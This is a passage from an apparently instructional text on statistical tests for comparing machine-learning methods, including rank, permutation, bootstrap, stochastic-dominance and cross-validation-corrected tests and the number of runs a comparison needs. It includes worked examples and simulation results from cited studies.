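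The null hypothesis here is that both methods produce the same distribution of scores, which is a stronger claim than equal means. The test can therefore reject when the means are equal but the spreads differ, especially if one method has many more runs than the other. With larger samples, researchers try a random selection of relabellings instead of all of them. They should include the observed labelling in that selection, because otherwise the p-value can be zero.

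The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses only the order of the scores. Its statistic U is the number of pairs, each made up of one run of A and one run of B, in which A's run has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 25 pairs. A's score of 80.9 is higher than three of B's scores, 81.2 and 81.5 are each higher than four, and A's other two scores are higher than all five, so U = 21. Of the 252 equally likely orderings, 12 give a U of 21 or more and another 12 give 4 or less, so p = 24/252, or 0.095.

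In general, this test assesses whether P(A>B), the chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B, differs from one half. Guides often describe it as a test of medians, as Minku's teaching slides *Statistical Comparison of Algorithms* do, but that is right only if the two distributions have the same shape and spread.

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated two methods with the same median score. One method's scores came from a normal distribution and the other's from a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The Mann–Whitney test rejected far more often than 5 per cent of the time, and more often still as the samples grew. Colas and colleagues count these rejections as false positives. But a score from the log-normal distribution beats one from the normal distribution more than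 half the time, so the test was detecting a real difference, though not one in medians.

In another of their experiments, both methods had symmetric, two-peaked distributions with the same centre, but one had twice the spread. The test wrongly rejected more than 10 per cent of the time at every sample size, even though neither method won more often. The p-value calculation assumes identical distributions, so it is inaccurate when the spreads differ. The Brunner–Munzel test is a better choice in that case because it is a variant that allows for unequal spreads, much as Welch's test does.

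Colas and colleagues also advise against the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Henderson and colleagues had recommended for reinforcement learning. The test detects any difference between two distributions, including a difference in spread alone, so a significant result does not establish which method is better.

### The smallest p-value a small experiment can give

Tests that count arrangements of the scores, such as the exact Mann–Whitney test, have a minimum possible p-value that depends on the number of runs. With three runs of each method, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. The two most extreme results are that every run of A beats every run of B, or the reverse, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/20. The difference therefore cannot be significant at the 5 per cent level, even if A scores 95 every time and B scores 40.

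| Runs of each method | Lowest p, unpaired (Mann–Whitney or permutation) | Lowest p, paired (sign-flip) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

Welch's test has no such lower limit on its p-value, because it assumes a shape for the distribution of results and extrapolates from it. With three runs per method, a wide gap between the methods and little spread within each can give a tiny p-value. The reliability of that p-value depends on the assumed shape, which three runs are too few to check.

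### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap treats the observed scores as if they were the whole distribution. The researcher draws five scores with replacement from A's five, does the same for B, and records the difference in means. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the researcher rejects the hypothesis of equal means.

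On the worked data, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.0 points. It excludes zero, although the three tests above all gave p-values over 0.05. This is not extra evidence of a difference. The interval is about a quarter narrower than Welch's because five scores usually understate the spread of the distribution they came from, and this simple bootstrap does not correct for that.

The same disagreement has occurred with real runs. Colas and colleagues compared two ways of adding exploratory noise to a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with five runs of each in a pilot experiment. Welch's test gave p = 0.1, while the bootstrap interval excluded zero. The difference was probably real, since both tests detected it in an experiment with ten runs of each. But when Colas and colleagues split runs of a single algorithm into groups of five, the bootstrap found a difference about 10 per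 cent of the time, twice the intended rate.

*Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) suggests the bootstrap for small samples, but Colas and colleagues (2019) concluded from simulations that nobody should use it with fewer than 50 runs per method. The simulations are the better guide. Bootstrap methods that correct for small samples exist, but a method that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution still does not make five runs representative of it.

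### Stochastic dominance

Two methods can rank differently depending on the summary chosen. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, give an example from Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, who trained a model thousands of times, with different settings and seeds, to label words by part of speech. The training procedure Adam gave a higher mean accuracy than RMSprop (92.2 per cent against 91.9), but RMSprop had the higher median (93.5 against 93.2) and the best single run.

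Dror and colleagues proposed in 2019 to compare the whole distributions. Method A *stochastically dominates* B if, whatever score one picks, a run of A is at least as likely as a run of B to exceed it. Equivalently, A's worst tenth of runs is no worse than B's worst tenth, A's median is no lower than B's, and so on at every quantile. Real distributions often cross somewhere, so the test measures how badly they violate the order:

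ε = ∫<sub>V</sub> (F<sup>−1</sup>(t) − G<sup>−1</sup>(t))² dt / ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (F<sup>−1</sup>(t) − G<sup>−1</sup>(t))² dt

F<sup>−1</sup>(t) and G<sup>−1</sup>(t) are the scores below which a fraction t of A's and B's runs fall, and V is the range of t in which B's score is higher. The ratio ε is 0 if A dominates completely and 1 if B does.

With five runs per method, subtracting the other method's sorted scores from A's gives differences of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. All favour A, so ε = 0. If A's worst run had scored 79.0 instead of 80.9, the first difference would be −0.9. The squared differences would then sum to 5.52, with 0.81 coming from that negative difference, so ε would be 0.81/5.52 ≈ 0.15.

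The null hypothesis is that the true ε is at least some threshold τ. The researcher estimates ε, uses bootstrapping to find the standard error of that estimate, and adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate to get an upper bound, ε<sub>min</sub>. If the bound is below τ, the researcher concludes that A is *almost stochastically dominant*. The theory assumes that scores lie in a bounded range without gaps, and some of its steps hold only for very large samples.

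The choice of τ has a large effect on the false positive rate. When Ulmer and colleagues drew five scores for each method from the same normal distribution, the test declared A better in 21.6 per cent of trials with τ = 0.5 and in 6 per cent with τ = 0.2. They recommend 0.2, but earlier users had often chosen 0.5, since any value below it means that A comes closer to dominating than B does. *Kompetencer* (2022), a study of classifying skills in Danish job advertisements, compared every pair of its models with this test, using five seeds each and τ = 0.5. It also tightened the confidence level to allow for the number of comparisons, which would have removed some false positives.

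With τ = 0.2, the test becomes more conservative as the sample grows. At 20 runs each, its false positive rate in the same simulation was 2.8 per cent, but it missed a true difference of a third of a standard deviation 85 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the t-test. Ulmer and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile because they consider false positives the worse error in empirical research.

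ε is a poor measure of the size of a difference, a weakness they do not stress. If two methods' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the better method dominates completely, with a true ε of 0, whether it leads by ten points or a hundredth of a point. If the distributions are identical, ε is zero divided by zero, and the value computed from a sample is only noise.

Later versions of the test address other limits. With many models, there may be no single threshold τ that ranks them consistently. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) avoids the threshold by scoring each model on its violations against all the others and comparing those scores. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends dominance to several metrics and accounts for how they vary together.

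### When the runs come in pairs

Now suppose each run of A used the same data split as the corresponding run of B. The researcher can then analyse the five differences, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.0. Their mean is still 1.06, but their standard deviation is only 0.15, so the standard error falls from 0.514 to 0.068. A paired t-test gives t = 15.6 and p of about 0.0001, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.25 points.

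An exact test on the same differences gives much weaker evidence. If the methods were equal, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so a *sign-flip test* compares the observed mean with the means from all 32 ways of assigning signs. The observed differences are all positive, which is the most extreme result possible, and p = 2/32, or 0.0625. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, has the same minimum p-value. The t-test's p-value of 0.0001 is smaller only because the test assumes that the differences are normally distributed.

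Pairing is legitimate if the two runs in a pair shared something by design, even if only a seed number, and the researcher fixed the pairs before seeing any scores.

If the ten runs were unrelated, the pairs depend only on the order in which the scores were written down, and that order can be manipulated. Sorting both lists from best to worst and matching them in order gives the pairs above, and the same t of 15.6. Matching A's best with B's worst gives t = 1.5 and p = 0.21, even though the scores and the gap are the same.

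Researchers must also decide whether to pair runs before they see the results. A researcher who tries both analyses and reports the smaller p-value has two chances of a false positive. In the worked example, the paired and unpaired analyses would support opposite conclusions, so the paper should say which one the researcher planned and what the runs in each pair shared.

### How the tests compare in simulations

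Colas and colleagues ran six tests on artificial scores from normal, log-normal and two-peaked distributions. The table gives some of their results for normally distributed scores with a true difference of one standard deviation. Each entry is the percentage of 10,000 simulated experiments in which the test found a significant difference.

| Runs of each method | Welch | Mann–Whitney | Permutation | Bootstrap |
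|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 0 | 25.1 | 41.1 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 20.5 | 29.5 | 46.1 |
| 10 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |
| 20 | 86.2 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 89.4 |

The bootstrap appears to be the most powerful test only because it rejects too easily, whether or not the methods differ. With 20 runs the columns are nearly equal, and the choice of test matters much less than the number of runs.

The top entry in the permutation column must come from a fault in this particular implementation. An exact permutation test with three runs per method cannot give a p-value below 0.10, so it should never reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, but this one did in a quarter of the experiments. The advice from Colas and colleagues against using permutation tests with fewer than ten runs therefore does not apply to an exact version. In simulations by Ulmer and colleagues with five normally distributed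 scores per method, the false positive rate was 2.9 per cent for a permutation test, 4.8 per cent for the t-test and 8.5 per cent for the bootstrap.

Artificial distributions may not resemble real ones, so Colas and colleagues also trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on Half-Cheetah. They shifted the final scores so that both algorithms had the same centre, drew small samples and applied each test. The only rise in false positives they noticed, compared with the artificial normal scores, was a small one for a t-test applied to ranks. Without the shift, SAC led by 0.93 standard deviations. Detecting this lead 80 per cent of the time took 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm with tests of means, and 15 to 20 with tests based on ranks.

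They recommend Welch's test as the most robust overall. Even with many runs, its false positive rate reached about 10 per cent in some comparisons involving a skewed distribution, so they suggest lowering the threshold from 0.05 to, say, 0.01 when in doubt. That is sensible for a surprising claim, but it makes a small experiment even less likely to detect a real difference.

### How large is the difference?

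For unpaired runs, Cohen's d is usually the gap divided by the pooled standard deviation. Here the pooled standard deviation is √((0.743 + 0.577)/2), or 0.81 points, so d = 1.3. This is a large effect, but with only five runs per method, the 95 per cent interval for d extends from slightly below 0 to about 2.7.

The divisor also depends on the experimental design. Fixing the data split, or otherwise reducing variation between runs, shrinks the divisor and makes d larger without improving the method. Two papers can report the same gap in points but very different values of d because they randomised different things. It is therefore best to report d alongside the gap in points.

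The Vargha–Delaney measure, which András Vargha and Harold Delaney proposed in 2000, is an estimate of P(A>B) that counts ties as half. It equals U divided by the number of contests, here 21/25 or 0.84. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to win. If both methods have normal distributions with equal spread, the two measures are linked by

P(A>B) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Values of d of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 then correspond to probabilities of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71. The probability is easy to explain and does not depend on the units of the score. But it stops at 1: once every run of A beats every run of B, a lead of half a point and a lead of twenty points look the same.

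### A rule based on the probability of outperforming

Enough runs can make even a trivial difference significant, so Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions. The researcher runs both methods in pairs, estimates P(A>B) as the share of pairs that A wins, and resamples the pairs to get a 95 per cent interval. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, which makes the result *significant*, and the upper end is above 0.75, which makes it *meaningful*. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks, and they leave each research community to set its own value.

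The second condition excludes only differences that the data show to be small, so A can meet it with an estimate below 0.75. If A wins 33 of 50 pairs, the estimate is 0.66 and the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.79, so A passes.

To measure the rule's error rates, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated scores with the variances they had measured on those tasks. They tested the rule against two common practices, comparing one run of each method and comparing averages over 50 runs. A missed improvement is a case where the true P(A>B) was above 0.75 but the rule did not favour A.

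| Rule | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| P(A>B) with 50 pairs | about 5% | about 30% |

The proposed rule had roughly the same error rates when the simulated researcher tuned hyperparameters only once, but Bouthillier and colleagues cannot guarantee that this will always be the case.

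The middle row is not evidence against comparing means in general, because the "average" rule in this simulation used a fixed threshold rather than a t-test. It declared A better only if A's average lead exceeded 1.9952σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. Bouthillier and colleagues fitted that number so that the threshold matched the average improvement in published results. With normal scores, a true lead of that size means that A wins 92 per cent of the time, so the rule was bound to miss most smaller improvements, however many runs it averaged.

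The threshold in a t-test depends on the variance and the number of runs. With 50 independent runs of each method, a lead of about 0.39σ, a fifth of the fixed threshold, is significant. If the true P(A>B) were 0.75, the true lead would be 0.95σ, and the t-test would detect it more than 99 per cent of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues themselves identify the fixed threshold as the main problem with the averages.

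Their rule can also fail badly on small samples. In the worked data, A wins all five pairs, so every resample also contains five wins, and the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1. A therefore passes the rule with apparent certainty, although a sign-flip test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.0625. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this kind of bootstrap only for probabilities below 0.95, and their simulation used 50 pairs.

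If the runs are not paired, they advise matching them at random. With the worked data, the estimate would then be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, depending on the matching. Using all 25 contests always gives 0.84.

### Means or ranks?

Suppose method A scores 82 in nine runs out of ten and 50 in the tenth, while method B always scores 81. A random run of A beats B 90 per cent of the time, so A is ahead when runs are compared by rank, but its mean is only 78.8, which is lower than B's. The mean is the better guide for a team that retrains every night and uses the resulting model whatever its score, but not for someone who can detect a bad run and train again.

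Rank-based tests have more statistical power when both methods' scores are skewed in the same way. In simulations by Colas and colleagues with log-normal scores, 20 runs per method and a shift of half a standard deviation, the Mann–Whitney test detected the difference 63 per cent of the time and Welch's test 40 per cent. A few extreme runs inflate the standard deviation, which weakens Welch's test, but they hardly affect the ranks.

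The advantage reverses when the two methods have different spreads. For two-peaked distributions with the same relative shift, but one twice as wide as the other, Welch's test had a power of 94 per cent with 100 runs of each method, while the Mann–Whitney test had 55 per cent. New methods often differ from old ones in stability as well as average score, so the popular advice to use a rank test whenever scores are not normal is unsafe.

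For most claims that A improves on B by some number of points, Welch's test and its interval are a reasonable default, because they concern the difference in mean scores. P(A>B) is a useful addition, particularly for readers who will train only once. With as few as five runs, a paper can also print all the scores, so that readers can see a crash that would be diluted in the mean and hidden in the ranks.

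## Comparisons that reuse the same data

When researchers split one data set in several ways, the resulting runs share much of their data. The tests in the previous section then tend to give p-values that are too small, because they assume that the runs are independent.

The usual way to reuse data is *cross-validation*. The researcher divides the data into k equal parts, called *folds*, trains methods A and B on all but one fold, and tests them on the remaining fold. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Ten folds give ten differences between A and B. No example appears in two test sets, but any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold is also in the training sets of the other nine rounds.

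Dietterich illustrates the effect with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. Suppose the data contain a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another, and the researcher uses two folds. If the whole small cluster lands in one fold, the classifier does badly in both rounds. In one round, the training set has no examples of the small class, so the classifier gets all of that class wrong. In the other, the small cluster is in the training set and can cause the classifier to mislabel members of the large class. If half the small cluster lands in each fold, the classifier does well in both rounds, so the two scores tend to be high or low together depending on the split.

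### The corrected t-test

Let V be the true variance of the difference on one fold, and ρ the correlation between the differences on any two folds. As with runs that share fixed choices, the mean of the k differences has variance V/k + ((k−1)/k)ρV. An ordinary paired t-test uses s²/k instead, where s² is the sample variance of the differences. This is too small for two reasons. It leaves out the second term, and s² itself underestimates V, because correlated folds resemble each other. On average, s² equals V(1−ρ). Putting the two together gives

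variance of the mean = (1/k + ρ/(1−ρ)) × the expected value of s².

Unfortunately, the data do not reveal ρ. The k differences supply a mean and a sample variance, which are not enough to determine three unknowns: the true mean, V and ρ. In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio proposed setting ρ to the share of the data held out for testing. Then ρ/(1−ρ) equals n<sub>test</sub>/n<sub>train</sub>, the ratio of test examples to training examples, and the test statistic becomes

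t = d̄ / √((1/k + n<sub>test</sub>/n<sub>train</sub>) s²)

where d̄ is the mean difference. The only change from the ordinary test is that 1/k + n<sub>test</sub>/n<sub>train</sub> replaces 1/k.

With ten folds, n<sub>test</sub>/n<sub>train</sub> is 1/9, so the correction raises the variance multiplier from 0.1 to 0.211 and increases the standard error by a factor of about 1.45 (√2.11). Suppose algorithm A leads by 1.0 point on average and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The ordinary standard error is 0.38, which gives t = 2.64 and p = 0.03. The corrected standard error is 0.55, which gives t = 1.81 and p = 0.10.

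The correction matters more when the researcher repeats the cross-validation with new random folds. Thirty repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation give 300 differences. If their standard deviation is still 1.2 points, the ordinary standard error falls to 0.07 and would keep shrinking towards zero with more repetitions. The corrected standard error is 0.41 and cannot fall below 0.40, because reshuffling adds no new examples.

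The result depends on the guess for ρ. If the true correlation between ten folds were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the uncorrected standard error would have to be multiplied by 2.3, and the corrected test would still produce too many false positives. If the folds were uncorrelated, the correction would make the standard error 45 per cent too large, and the test would miss some real differences.

### Dietterich's 5×2 test

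In 1998, the most popular way to compare algorithms in machine learning was to split the data at random into training and test sets, repeat this many times, and apply a paired t-test to the differences. The test sets overlap as well as the training sets, and Dietterich concluded that nobody should use this procedure. The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation did better, but still gave somewhat too many false positives. Dietterich's own solution reduced the overlap.

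In the *5×2 cross-validation test*, the researcher divides the data at random into two halves, trains both methods on the first half and tests them on the second, then swaps the halves. This gives two differences between the methods, d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub>, whose sample variance is s² = (d<sub>1</sub>−d<sub>2</sub>)²/2. The researcher does this five times with new random halves, training each method ten times in all. The test statistic is d<sub>1</sub> from the first repetition divided by the square root of the average of the five variances. The researcher compares it with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

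Dietterich chose each part of this design to fix a problem seen in experiments. Using two folds keeps the test sets large and ensures that the two training sets in each repetition share no examples. The numerator is a single difference because the mean over all the folds was occasionally far from the true value, which made t very large. Five repetitions worked better than fewer or more, because fewer left the variance estimate noisy and more made the dependence between repetitions a problem. Dietterich had no proof that five was the best number, and acknowledged that several of the test's independence assumptions are false.

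Using only one difference in the numerator wastes much of the data. Suppose the five pairs of differences are (1.5, 0.7), (0.4, 1.6), (1.1, 0.5), (0.2, 1.8) and (1.3, 0.9). The variances within the pairs average 0.516, so t = 1.5/0.718 = 2.09 and p = 0.09. But the order of the folds is arbitrary, and p would be 0.05 if 1.8 came first or 0.79 if 0.2 did. A later version by Alpaydın, which Williams describes as more robust, combines several of these statistics into an F-test.

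### How often researchers ignore the overlap

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades, but few researchers who use cross-validation take it into account. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, searched leading biomedical journals for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare models. Of the 1,875 papers they found, 54 per cent did not clearly report any significance test or confidence interval. Only 210 described a test on cross-validation results well enough to judge, and 204 of those (97 per cent) used one that assumes independent folds. The proportion was no lower in more recent papers, in journals with stricter policies, or among studies that shared their data and code.

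To measure how often tests find a difference that isn't there, Zeng and colleagues created comparisons in which neither model had an advantage. They drew between 100 and 2,000 examples from a larger data set and made two copies. They shuffled the labels of the same fraction of examples in each copy, choosing the shuffles independently, then applied the same algorithm and folds to both. The resulting models differed but had equal expected performance, so a sound test should find a difference at most 5 per cent of the time. The data came from image recognition, brain imaging, ecology and systems biology. Varying the sample size, the amount of shuffling and the way of choosing hyperparameters gave 420 scenarios.

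With one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test wrongly found a difference about 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 77 per cent with 30 rounds and approached 100 per cent as more were added. Any finite data set slightly favours one model by chance, and if each repetition is counted as new data, that chance difference will eventually become statistically significant. Some papers instead treat each test example as a separate observation in the significance test. In one of the four data sets, this raised the false positive rate for a single round from 24 to 38 per cent.

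These rates are close to what the Nadeau–Bengio correction implies. The third column of the table shows how much the correction enlarges the standard error. The fourth shows the false positive rate that an ordinary paired t-test would have if the guess for ρ were correct and the differences were normally distributed.

| Cross-validation | Differences | Growth in standard error | Implied false positives | Found by Zeng and colleagues |
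|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 folds, once | 5 | 1.50 | 14% | – |
| 5 folds, 5 times | 25 | 2.69 | 45% | – |
| 10 folds, once | 10 | 1.45 | 15% | 19% |
| 10 folds, 30 times | 300 | 5.86 | 74% | 77% |

The second row matters because current guidance recommends that design. Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025), in *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning*, advise drug-discovery researchers to repeat five-fold cross-validation five times. They call the 25 results "sufficiently independent" for a standard analysis, which for two methods reduces to a paired t-test. In their own experiment, this design estimated the variance more accurately than Dietterich's 5×2 procedure, which they consider too weak for modern data sets. This accuracy is a reason to collect the 25 scores, but the scores are still not independent, so a researcher can split the data this way and then apply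 the corrected t-test.

Zeng and colleagues propose a test that estimates the correlation from the data instead of guessing it. In their *SHARP* test (short for split-half repeated), the researcher randomly splits the data in half, runs a complete cross-validation within each half, and averages the differences between the algorithms there. The two averages share no examples, so they are independent, and the gap between them shows how much such an average varies between samples. Repeating this with new random halves also lets the researcher estimate the correlation between repetitions.

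In the 420 scenarios, SHARP and the 5×2 test both controlled false positives, but SHARP with five folds detected real differences more often than the 5×2 test, by an average of 27.8 percentage points. The corrected t-test had almost as much power as SHARP, but its false positive rate was clearly above 5 per cent in 19 per cent of scenarios with five folds and 44 per cent with ten. It did control false positives when Zeng and colleagues simulated the comparisons in another way.

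SHARP's drawback is that it trains models on less data. With five folds inside each half, every model trains on only 40 per cent of the data, compared with 80 per cent in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. A method that needs many examples may therefore lose a comparison that it would win with the larger training set. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP in general but the corrected t-test when data are scarce. For most researchers, the corrected test with five folds is the easier improvement, because it changes one line of the analysis and leaves the training as it is.

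A paper should state the number of folds and repetitions and how many values went into the test. Averaging the folds within each repetition and then applying the Nadeau–Bengio formula to those averages produces many false positives, because whole repetitions are more strongly correlated than single folds. An unsound test does not make a finding false. As Zeng and colleagues stress, the average difference is still a valid estimate, and a large one may still be significant under a sound test.

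### Two trained models and one test set

A researcher choosing between two existing models does not need cross-validation. If both models answer the same test questions, and each answer is either right or wrong, the researcher can use *McNemar's test*. Suppose the results on 1,000 questions are as follows.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 838 | 62 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 |

A scores 90.0 per cent and B 87.8. The 898 questions on which both were right or both were wrong cannot separate the models. If the models were equally accurate, the other 102 questions should divide about evenly, so the test measures how uneven the division of 62 to 40 is:

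(|62 − 40| − 1)² / (62 + 40) = 21²/102 = 4.32

The 1 subtracted in the numerator adjusts for counts being whole numbers. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives p = 0.04. An older test compares the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. It would give p = 0.12 here because it does not account for the models mostly getting the same questions wrong.

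The p-value of 0.04 applies only to these two trained models. Each algorithm ran once, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary if the algorithms were trained again. Dietterich says that researchers should use McNemar's test to compare algorithms only if they believe this variation is small. But he also recommends the test for algorithms that need too much computation to run more than once, because it gave few false positives in simulations.

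That recommendation is less suitable now, because the simulations behind it used small data sets. Suppose two runs of the same algorithm disagree on 10 per cent of questions, and the true accuracy of a run has a standard deviation of one point. With 100 test questions, chance in which questions are drawn outweighs the difference between the runs, and McNemar's test would find a significant difference about 7 per cent of the time. With 10,000 questions, it would find one about 67 per cent of the time, because it then detects real differences between runs of one algorithm, as the significance test used by Reimers and Gurevych did.

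### Several runs on one test set

The remedy is to train each method several times and score every run on the same test set. The researcher can then ask how the methods compare on this benchmark, or how they would compare on new questions of the same kind. Knopov and Shvai write the relation between the two answers as

Δ(T) = Δ + d<sub>A</sub>(T) − d<sub>B</sub>(T)

Here Δ(T) is the expected difference between the methods on test set T, Δ is the expected difference over all questions of that kind, and d<sub>A</sub>(T) and d<sub>B</sub>(T) measure how well the questions in T suit each method. If T is easy, both methods gain equally and the effect cancels, but if T happens to contain a few more of the questions that A tends to get right, A gains an advantage that more runs cannot remove.

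Welch's t-test on the run scores tests for a difference on this benchmark, which is enough for a claim about a leaderboard. To make a claim about new questions, the researcher must also account for chance in which questions were chosen, either by testing each run on a fresh sample or by resampling the existing questions. Neither method shows whether the benchmark represents the wider task, which can only be checked with further benchmarks.

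The *two-level bootstrap* resamples runs and questions together. Suppose there are five runs of each method and 1,000 questions. The researcher draws five runs of A with replacement, perhaps runs 2, 2, 4, 5 and 1, and five runs of B in the same way. The researcher then draws 1,000 questions with replacement and rescores all the selected runs on them, so the methods are still compared on the same questions. The difference between the two average scores is one bootstrap result. The researcher repeats the procedure a few thousand times and computes the interval from the results, as in the ordinary bootstrap. Sellam and colleagues published a procedure of this kind, the *Multi-Bootstrap*, along with the MultiBERTs in 2022.

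Knopov and Shvai simulated how often such intervals contain the true difference. Their simulated models distinguished between two kinds of item, and all were tested on the same 2,000 items of each kind. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of the other. The true difference between the methods was zero. They varied the number of runs from 2 to 12 and the standard deviation between runs from 0.002 to 0.01, and simulated each combination 1,000 times.

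In these simulations, the item-only intervals contained the true difference just 53 per cent of the time when the runs differed most. The two-level intervals did much better, but their accuracy depended on the number of runs and the source of the noise.

| Standard deviation between runs | Number of runs | Coverage of the two-level 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 83.5% |
| 0.01 | 5 to 8 | 94–95% |
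| 0.005 | 2 to 12 | 96–99% |
| 0.002 | 2 to 12 | 98–100% |

The interval is too narrow with two runs because the bootstrap estimate of the variance of a mean of n values is, on average, only (n−1)/n of the true variance, which is half when n = 2. If noise from the items is negligible, the interval extends from A's worse score minus B's better score to A's better score minus B's worse score, so it contains zero unless both runs of one method beat both runs of the other. With identical methods, that happens by chance in 2 of the 6 possible orderings, so the coverage is only 67 per cent. When the runs' scores on each item were more strongly correlated, coverage fell to 72.5 per cent with two runs and was only 89.7 per cent with five.

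When the runs barely differ, the interval is too wide rather than too narrow. Some of the noise is specific to each pairing of a run with an item, and resampling both runs and items counts this noise about three times. The extra width reduces power but does not produce false claims.

Knopov and Shvai also analysed a real comparison with two runs of each method. The two-level 95 per cent interval for the difference in AUROC ran from −0.005 to 0.016. The Welch interval was wider, from −0.032 to 0.043, even though it was only a 90 per cent interval. The two-level interval should have been wider, because it is supposed to cover an extra source of uncertainty. With two or three runs, they recommend the Welch interval, which applies only to this benchmark. The two-level bootstrap becomes useful from about five runs.

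### One fixed test set or many random splits

A fixed test set lets researchers compare their results with published scores, and its items are independent, so the analysis needs no correction for overlapping folds. But every conclusion depends on one division of the data. Ash and colleagues compare this to a laboratory experiment with a single replicate. They add that when many researchers try many methods on the same test set, some methods will look better only because they suit that split.

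Repeated splits are most useful when the data set is small. Suppose a data set has 1,000 molecules and the two methods' models disagree on 10 per cent of them. With a fixed test set of 200 molecules, the choice of test molecules alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Five-fold cross-validation tests on all 1,000, which reduces this to 1.0 point, and also shows how the methods respond to different training sets. Zeng and colleagues also advise against a single split when the sample is small.

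Repeated splits are less useful with very large data sets and may take too much computation. Ash and colleagues suggest that careful statistical analysis also matters less for such data sets, because even small differences are likely to be significant. That is true when comparing two trained models, but each method still needs repeated training runs. It is usually better to use the same computation for at least five runs per method, evaluated on a large fixed test set.

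Random splits can also fail to reflect how a model will be used. In a chemical data set, they often put closely related molecules in both the training and test sets, so a method that mostly memorises can score well. If chemists will use the model on new families of molecules, each family should stay on one side of the split. Ash and colleagues point out that this is compatible with cross-validation as long as the families form separate groups of roughly equal size. For a forecasting model, the test data should come later than the training data. In both cases, a single realistic split can be more informative than a hundred random ones, because averaging over random splits does not remove an error they all share.

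## How many runs to make, and how to show that two methods perform equally well

Before the experiment, a researcher should work out how many runs the claim needs, because every run takes computing time. The number depends on how much scores vary between runs, how small a difference the researcher wants to detect, and how often the researcher is willing to be wrong. A claim that two methods perform equally well needs its own calculation and test, because a test for a difference can't support it.

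### Counting the runs for a difference

Suppose the scores of methods A and B both have standard deviation σ, and the researcher trains each method n times. The observed gap between the means then varies around the true gap, Δ, with a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test with threshold α finds a significant difference when the observed gap exceeds z<sub>1−α/2</sub> standard errors, where z<sub>q</sub> is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. For the observed gap to exceed that threshold with probability 1−β, the power, the true gap must lie a further z<sub>1−β</sub> standard errors above it:

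Δ = (z<sub>1−α/2</sub> + z<sub>1−β</sub>) σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2σ²(z<sub>1−α/2</sub> + z<sub>1−β</sub>)²/Δ²

With the usual threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80 per cent, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula becomes 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². If runs have a standard deviation of 1 point and the researcher wants to detect a gap of 1 point, each method needs 16 runs. If the standard deviation is 5 points and the gap is 2, each needs about 99.

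The formula treats σ as known. A t-test has to estimate σ from the same runs, which raises the count slightly.

| True gap, in standard deviations | Runs per method (formula) | Runs per method (t-test) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 394 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,571 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed, because the gap is squared in the formula. If the typical improvement in a field shrinks from 1 point to 0.1 points, confirming each improvement takes a hundred times as many runs. Stricter error rates require relatively few extra runs. With σ and Δ both at 1 point, raising the power to 90 per cent takes 22 runs instead of 16, and lowering the threshold to 0.01 takes 24.

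For paired runs, Krishnamachari's corresponding formula is roughly 8 × (s/Δ)² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If the paired scores are uncorrelated, this again comes to 16 pairs when σ and Δ are equal. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of pairs. A figure caption in the same guide gives nearly 80 pairs for a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, but the formula gives about 200, and 80 pairs would detect such a gap less than half the time.

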